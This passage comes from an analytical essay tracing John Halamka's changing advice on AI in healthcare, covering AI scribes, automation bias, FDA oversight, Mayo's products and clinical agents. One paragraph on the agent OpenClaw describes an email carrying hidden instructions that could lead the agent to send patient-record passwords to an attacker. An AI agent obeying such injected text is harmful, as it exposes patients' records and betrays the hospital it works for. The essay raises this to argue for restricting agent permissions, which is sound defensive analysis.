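They also address the worry that doctors who no longer write their own notes may reason less carefully. They quote a physician who fears that fluent AI text makes it easier to skip the work of sorting through uncertainty. They reply that AI scribes also reduce interruptions and mental load, which "may offset" any such effect.

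The reply is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true. Olson and colleagues measured how demanding clinicians found writing notes, and a task can feel easier because the person is doing less of the thinking. In an example from Yazdany's slides, an older note on a patient with lupus explained why a swelling on the forehead was puzzling and why reducing steroids came first. The scribe's version of such a plan was a list of drugs and doses. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe for that part of the note, because writing it is part of the thinking. Other doctors could also leave the history to the software and write the assessment themselves, though they would save less time.

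### Why a signature can miss the error

A doctor who was in the room has a fair chance of spotting an invented examination, because the false words are on the page. Omissions are harder to catch because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, the doctor has to notice that something is missing and then remember what it was, often with the next patient waiting.

Good prose makes errors harder to catch. Halamka told Kahn he had heard from an industry leader that people trust a language model because its output is "so compelling", and feel good about it even when it is completely false. He was thinking mainly of patients who consult chatbots. Lee made the same point about clinical notes, which look professional and complete even when they are not.

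Halamka co-wrote *The digital scribe* in 2018, which warned of automation bias, according to Leung (2025) in *AI Scribes in Health Care*. The 2018 paper also described a possible later stage in which software handles documentation by itself and refers only exceptions to a human. That would remove the routine signature on which his low-risk rating now depends.

There is little direct evidence on how often doctors catch a scribe's mistakes. Anderson and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients and frequently missed clinically relevant errors. They also cite dictation-software research that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of notes clinicians had already signed.

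In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. They may not have been careless, because the doctors who rated drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them. The differences between doctors are more troubling. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty and taste must explain part of that, but the doctors probably weren't all checking to the same standard.

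Careful checking also takes up the time the scribe was bought to save. Topaz cited a large Swedish study in which clinicians thought they spent 4.7 minutes on each note, but their measured editing time was 93 seconds. Anderson and colleagues add that licence fees may lead employers to expect more patients per day. According to Topaz, American liability falls mostly on clinicians and their organisations. The FDA also does not review many scribes, because they count as administrative tools.

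Checking is even harder when the clinician did not witness what the AI is summarising. In their column on oversight, Halamka and Cerrato praise ChatEHR, a Stanford tool that summarises a patient's record and answers questions about it. Its developers found 0.73 hallucinations and 1.6 inaccuracies per summary, which the column presents as a low rate. A doctor would have to read the record to find these errors, but the summary was meant to save the doctor from doing that.

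### When disagreeing costs too much

Halamka told Kahn that the heads of radiology departments at a meeting in Dublin said they "hate AI". He gave the example of a tool that is right in 95% of the cases it flags. In the other 5%, the radiologist has to document the reasons for overruling it, in case of a lawsuit. The department heads said this took more time than the correct flags saved.

If each correct flag saves 30 seconds, 95 of them save about 48 minutes. For the complaint to hold, the five wrong ones would have to take almost 10 minutes each, which would cancel the gain. A contested scan could take that long, and the wrong flags are more likely to cancel the gain if the radiologist would have seen most of the correct findings anyway. But the figures were Halamka's illustration, and he gave no measurements.

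Halamka blames a culture that holds AI to a stricter standard than people. The paperwork for rejecting a finding has a more immediate effect on review, because a tired doctor who can accept with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree has a reason to accept. The repeated emails to clinicians in Mayo's EAGLE trial created similar but milder pressure. Hospitals could make disagreements quicker to record without waiting for the culture to change.

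### Training and confidence scores

Halamka's first remedy is training. He told Kahn that medical schools still favour memorisation and are not preparing students to be "AI interpreters". He also said he doesn't want new doctors to "blindly accept" an AI's advice.

Such training exists but is far from universal. Mayo Clinic runs a programme on responsible AI use for staff, students and trainees. Its informatics chief, Edwina Bhaskaran, told TechTarget that Mayo asks clinicians who pilot a new tool whether it needs a worksheet or hands-on teaching. Harvard Medical School offers a two-day course for practising clinicians, most of whom have had no formal training in AI, according to its dean for external education. In Harvard Medical School's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors*, a medical educator says teachers have "barely begun" to prepare learners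 for these tools.

Training can teach doctors where to look for errors, although it can't make a missing line visible. Fox and colleagues found that failures clustered in allergies and medications, so a doctor with one minute should read those lines first. Hospitals can also find out where their own scribe goes wrong by rating its notes. The rating form in the Davis pilot took a median of 38 seconds per note.

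His second remedy, which nobody has built yet, is a confidence score for each answer from generative AI. It would let a reader tell advice rated 0.9 from advice rated 0.1.

Parts of the idea already work. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which an AI checker, given the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. The AI scribe in the burnout study let clinicians highlight a passage and see the transcript or hear the recording it came from. The system erased both after a short grace period.

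For scribes, what a note is checked against matters more than its score. "Continue tacrolimus" is reasonable advice for many patients, so a comparison with the medical literature could rate it highly even though the doctor said to stop. Only the conversation, or someone who remembers it, can reveal the error. Scoring each sentence would also miss a symptom that the scribe left out, because no sentence would mention it.

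## How did his position change between 2021 and 2025, and what has happened since?

Halamka's advice to start with low-risk uses is fairly recent. In 2021 he wrote mainly about clinical algorithms and how little their makers had tested them. In 2023, after ChatGPT had brought generative AI to the public, he began to stress the choice of which tasks to use AI for. By 2025 he was using the AI scribe as an example of a safe first use. The technology changed a great deal over those years, so his new advice does not always mean he changed his mind.

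### 2019: schedules and consent forms

Shortly before he moved to Mayo, Halamka headed a technology research centre at Beth Israel Deaconess. The hospital had a research grant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and spent it first on administrative problems. One project adjusted the schedules of the hospital's 41 operating theatres. In another, software found the consent form in the scanned paperwork that arrives before surgery and filed it in the patient's record, according to AWS's *Improving Patient Care with Machine Learning At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center*. If the software found no form, it flagged the record and a nurse followed up.

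This looks like the kind of first project he now recommends, since a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. It is worse if the software mistakes another page for a signed consent form, because then it alerts nobody. But Halamka's published comment on the programme was about lost productivity from "cumbersome clerical tasks", not risk. The hospital also planned to move on to assessing risk in intensive care.

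### 2021 and early 2022: soup without a label

At Mayo he turned to clinical software. On 30 September 2021, he and Cerrato argued on their blog, *Dispatch from the Digital Health Frontier*, that the FDA should look harder at whether medical AI works (Cerrato and Halamka, 2021). They cited a study by Eric Wu of Stanford and colleagues of 130 AI devices that the agency had cleared. For 126 of them, the evidence came from retrospective studies, which run the software on data from past patients. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows new patients to see what happens. The four devices that did have one must therefore all have been lower-risk, whereas Halamka would want prospective studies for the riskier devices.

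Other gaps were more basic. The makers of 93 devices reported no testing at more than one site, and for 59 devices there was no mention of how many patients were tested. The FDA had cleared a colonoscopy tool after a good trial of 685 patients in Italy, but the two columnists asked whether those patients were representative of Americans. They proposed a standard label for every algorithm, giving its intended use, its accuracy, and the data used to train and evaluate it.

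They were still open to clinical AI. Two weeks later they wrote warmly about another colonoscopy tool. In a randomised trial, it raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 20.3% to 29.1%. They also quoted a Mayo gastroenterologist who said the clinical importance of finding very small growths was still unknown.

Halamka also argued for labels in a podcast interview with Bill Russell, a former hospital technology chief, in This Week Health's *The Credibility of AI, the Future of the EHR, and Cultural Demands* (2022). He compared them to the label on a can of soup, which lets a shopper who sees that it contains 1,000 milligrams of sodium decide not to eat it. A hospital that buys an algorithm gets no such label, so it can't tell whether the developers used data from patients like its own. He wanted transparency about how developers had built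 an algorithm, and a way to test any algorithm on any hospital's data. He was less hopeful about explaining how an algorithm reaches its answer, which he said "we may not get to".

His main example of how AI could help was a misdiagnosis. A confused 24-year-old woman tested positive for cannabis, and an emergency physician blamed the drug and discharged her. She had severe meningitis and had taken the cannabis for her headache. Halamka thought software that could compare her with a million other confused women in their twenties would have pointed the physician to more likely causes. He said Mayo already had 14 algorithms on the market, including some that read a single-lead ECG from a watch.

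In the interview, he also made an early version of his case for human review. Planning radiotherapy for a complex tumour took a specialist about 16 hours. Mayo and Google had built an algorithm that drafted the plan in one hour, and a human then checked it. He said people could be far more productive if they were doing "review rather than authorship".

An AI scribe works on the same principle, but a bad radiotherapy plan could direct radiation into healthy tissue. So in early 2022 Halamka accepted a dangerous use of AI, provided that an expert reviewed the result. A specialist who saves 15 hours on a plan can also spend two of them checking it and still save 13, whereas checking a note could use up the minute or two that a scribe saves a doctor.

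By then he also wanted something like the AI scribe, a computer that would record the conversation between doctor and patient, with their consent, and turn it into a structured record, sparing doctors the data entry that federal rules required. He expected such a system to run into regulatory problems and wanted the rules changed. His enthusiasm for scribes in 2025 was therefore not new. But in neither this interview nor the 2021 columns did he advise hospitals to put administrative uses ahead of clinical ones.

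Another lasting worry from this period was that overworked clinicians would let algorithms make diagnoses for them. Cerrato and Halamka raised it in *Broad Expectant Dreams and Iron Wills*, an undated column probably from 2021 or 2022, and compared these clinicians with people who lose the habit of mental arithmetic because they own a calculator.

### 2023 and 2024: software he could not test

Halamka's first response to ChatGPT was much like his response to earlier algorithms. On 1 February 2023, Halamka and Cerrato called for guidelines on its ethical use in *Preparing for the World of Generative AI*. In an interview with the American Medical Association (AMA), probably from the same year, he said that generative AI "is not thought", but that ChatGPT had written a "perfect" first draft of a news release for him (AMA, *Why generative AI like ChatGPT cannot replace physicians*). The AMA's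 summary of the interview, which ChatGPT wrote, mentions weighing a lighter workload against the harm of wrong diagnoses. That is close to his later advice, but the wording isn't his.

He was clearer that summer, telling Siwicki in *Generative AI 'not reliable yet,' says Mayo Clinic's John Halamka* that generative AI was not yet transparent, consistent or reliable, and that this called for being "a little bit careful" about where to use it. The interview almost certainly dates from August 2023, because Siwicki mentions an opinion piece from "this past month" by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, and Mammoth Times' *Op-ed* (2023) carried that piece on 31 July.

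In 2021, Halamka's remedy for a doubtful algorithm was to test and label it. He had no equivalent test for a generative model because its answers vary. Hospitals could still control where they used one, which is why that choice now mattered so much.

Halamka did not list the safe uses in that interview, but Russell did in This Week Health's *Today* (2023), a podcast episode about Halamka's remarks. Russell favoured drafting notes because a physician reviews the draft before sending it. He granted that some physicians might send drafts unchecked, but said that would be "their own fault". Halamka's later case for scribes also relies on physician review.

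Generative AI was also changing quickly enough to make his examples outdated. At a conference in October 2023, he invited a reporter to ask ChatGPT to complete the sentence "women cannot". He predicted stereotypes such as "women cannot drive", which he said it had given him a couple of weeks earlier. According to MedCity News' *How Mayo Clinic Is Approaching Generative AI Risk Mitigation* (2023), ChatGPT instead replied that blanket statements about women were inappropriate. The reporter concluded that OpenAI had already refined the model, in which case a hospital that had tested it for bias in September would have had to test it again.

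Halamka said Mayo planned to train some models from scratch on its own de-identified clinical records, hoping to avoid the prejudices that models pick up from websites such as Reddit. This might reduce that kind of error, but it would not make a model answer the same question consistently.

By March 2024, Halamka had an example of how a model's inconsistency could harm a patient. In CXOTalk's *Data and AI Improve Patient Outcomes at the Mayo Clinic* (2024), he described giving a model a published case of a 59-year-old with crushing chest pain, low blood pressure and pain spreading to the left leg. When he asked for the diagnosis, the model named a heart attack and advised giving blood thinners immediately. When he asked which diagnosis a doctor must not miss, it named a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The second answer was correct, and he said blood thinners would have killed the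 patient.

The facts of the case were the same both times. A doctor who didn't already suspect a torn aorta most needed help, but would have been less likely to ask the useful question and more likely to get the dangerous answer. Halamka concluded that a doctor should never delegate a decision to AI. He cited a draft federal rule that, as he read it, would make a doctor who did so responsible for any bad result.

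He was still promoting clinical algorithms in the same interview. Mayo had developed more than 200, and about 30 were in daily clinical use. He also gave an early version of his advice to start from business problems, saying that hospital chief executives worry about negative margins, burnt-out staff and recruitment, and that none of them wakes up wanting an algorithm.

### 2025: from choosing a tool to limiting its freedom

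When Halamka endorsed AI scribes in February 2025, he told the same audience that no generative AI was free of hallucinations. Southwick quotes him calling Mayo's nursing scribe "good enough and low risk". His question had changed since 2023, from whether the technology was reliable to how much it mattered if it wasn't. This developed his earlier argument without contradicting it, because a hospital that can't measure how often a tool is wrong can still choose a task where most mistakes do little harm.

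In October he added autonomy as a factor, meaning how much the software may do without a person's approval. healthsystemCIO paraphrased his advice in a headline as matching autonomy to the risk of the workflow. This is more flexible than a list of safe tools. For example, prescription-renewal software could draft a renewal for a doctor to approve, renew a few low-risk drugs by itself, or renew everything. A hospital could allow the first long before the last.

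Matching autonomy to risk goes a little further than Halamka's position in March 2024, when he said a doctor should never delegate a decision, because it implies that some work needs less supervision. The two statements conflict only if that work includes clinical decisions, and he may have meant chores such as ordering supplies.

In *The Growing Power of AI Agents*, an undated column that cites a February 2025 paper, Halamka and Cerrato were "cautiously optimistic" about agents. Their examples came from research. One agent proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses, and another analyses biomedical data and writes laboratory protocols. Scientists can discard a bad hypothesis before it reaches a patient, so optimism about these tools gives little reason for optimism about agents on a hospital ward.

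### 2026: administrative tools that can act

Early in 2026, Halamka and Cerrato discussed a much more ordinary agent, OpenClaw, which clears inboxes, sends emails and manages calendars. Some healthcare organisations also use it to connect record systems that don't communicate well. In *Can Healthcare Providers “Claw” Their Way Out of Their Administrative Burdens?*, they relay a warning from the networking company Cisco, which called OpenClaw "a security nightmare", although by type of task it would be among the safest things a hospital could try.

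The danger comes from what the software has permission to do. OpenClaw can run commands on a computer and read and change its files. If a hospital lets it manage a clinic's inbox, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them. If it also has passwords for the patient record system, it could send them to the attacker. The agent could therefore expose every patient's record while doing clerical work, whereas a scribe that misheard a sentence would put an error in one note.

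Halamka usually asks what happens to the patient if the algorithm is wrong. In this case, the hospital also has to ask what the agent could do if somebody else controlled it. Cisco's warning gives hospitals a reason to restrict an agent's permissions even when its task is trivial. Halamka and Cerrato mention one attempted remedy, a version from the chipmaker Nvidia with more security and privacy features, and call OpenClaw "a work in progress".

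Halamka and Cerrato returned to the subject by August in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*. They point out that an agent can magnify a model's mistakes because it acts on the model's output, and that a chain of models can compound those mistakes. If an agent takes five steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time. They also warn of automation bias and say that badly introduced agents could increase paperwork.

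Mayo was already using one, the Enhanced Triage Agent, as part of a patient safety project, and a second agent was nearly finished. The project aims to give nurses a continuously updated score for dangers such as falls, infections and medication errors. Another Mayo agent explains prostate cancer patients' own records to them in plain English. In a published study, its content was accurate and safe, and patients' health confidence score rose from 9.9 to 13.9. The column gives no results for the triage agent.

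Halamka and Cerrato conclude that the benefits of agents so far "seem to outweigh their disadvantages". That is hard to reconcile with their observation that most studies of agents have not involved actual patients. One system they describe, MIRA, diagnosed more accurately than physicians in simulations built from real cases. This is promising, but in 2021 they criticised the FDA for relying on tests with past patients' data. Their conclusion is a general impression and not advice to deploy any particular agent, but they accepted weaker evidence for it than they had called for five years earlier.

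### The November 2026 launch

Mayo also moved further into clinical uses of generative AI in 2026. In June it announced plans with Microsoft for an advanced model to support treatment planning and earlier diagnosis (Olsen, 2026, *Mayo’s latest AI bet*). In November, Mayo Clinic Platform launched its decision support product, which includes a language-model chat for more than 35 specialties.

The chat tool answers questions about complex patients, so it belongs to the category Halamka called "harder" in 2025. Gelareh Zadeh, the Platform's chief medical officer, said that the product "does not replace clinical judgment", according to Pennic. Her statement fits Halamka's views, but it describes how clinicians should use the tool and doesn't address its accuracy.

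Mayo does not appear to have published a trial of the chat tool or figures for its accuracy. This falls short of the standard Halamka and Cerrato set in 2021, when they wanted a label with performance measures and details of the evaluation data, and treated the lack of prospective studies for high-risk devices as a shortcoming. Mayo may have done this testing privately, since the Platform reviews algorithms before approving them, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the product would need to see the results.

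Some features address his concerns. The tool cites medical literature, so a doctor can look up the source of a claim. However, a citation would not have helped much with the torn aorta, because a model can cite sound papers on treating heart attacks even when the patient isn't having one. Mayo also updates the tool daily. This brings in new drug warnings quickly, but the results of a test in November may not hold in December, so Mayo would have to keep testing it.

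The product's 22 calculators include established risk scores and others that Mayo investigators developed and validated. A hospital can check a risk score against what happened to patients, so buyers should judge the calculators separately from the rest of the product.

### A steady principle or a changing rule?

Halamka arguably kept the same principle and applied it to new tools. He asked for human review of radiotherapy plans in 2022 and of scribes' notes in 2025, and he has wanted labels and testing throughout. If so, his advice about first projects appeared when it did because generative AI was the first widely available kind of AI he could not test properly.

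Another possibility is that he relaxed his rule as hospitals, including his own, adopted more AI. In 2023 he called generative AI unreliable, in 2025 he endorsed it for notes, and in 2026 his organisation began selling it for clinical decisions. This looks like a planned move from paperwork to medicine, in which each stage became acceptable once the previous one was familiar.

Mayo's earlier work did not follow that progression. It had ECG algorithms on the market before Halamka was recommending AI scribes, and it had tested one of these algorithms in the EAGLE trial by 2021. In August of that year, Verily (2021), a health technology company owned by Google's parent, announced a two-year project with Mayo to build decision support for use during patient care. This was more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Mayo's ECG algorithms came early because doctors could check the results against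 heart scans, even though a missed case could do more harm than a badly worded sentence in a note.

The first reading therefore better explains how he chooses uses for AI, while the second is more persuasive about the evidence he requires, particularly given his August 2026 judgement on agents. But he has not become more relaxed in every respect. In their 2026 column on oversight, Halamka and Cerrato worried about providers "rushing to deploy" algorithms for both clinical and administrative work. The launch of the chat tool is weaker evidence that his own view changed, because Mayo Clinic Platform's decision to sell a product does not show what proof Halamka, its president, asked to see first.
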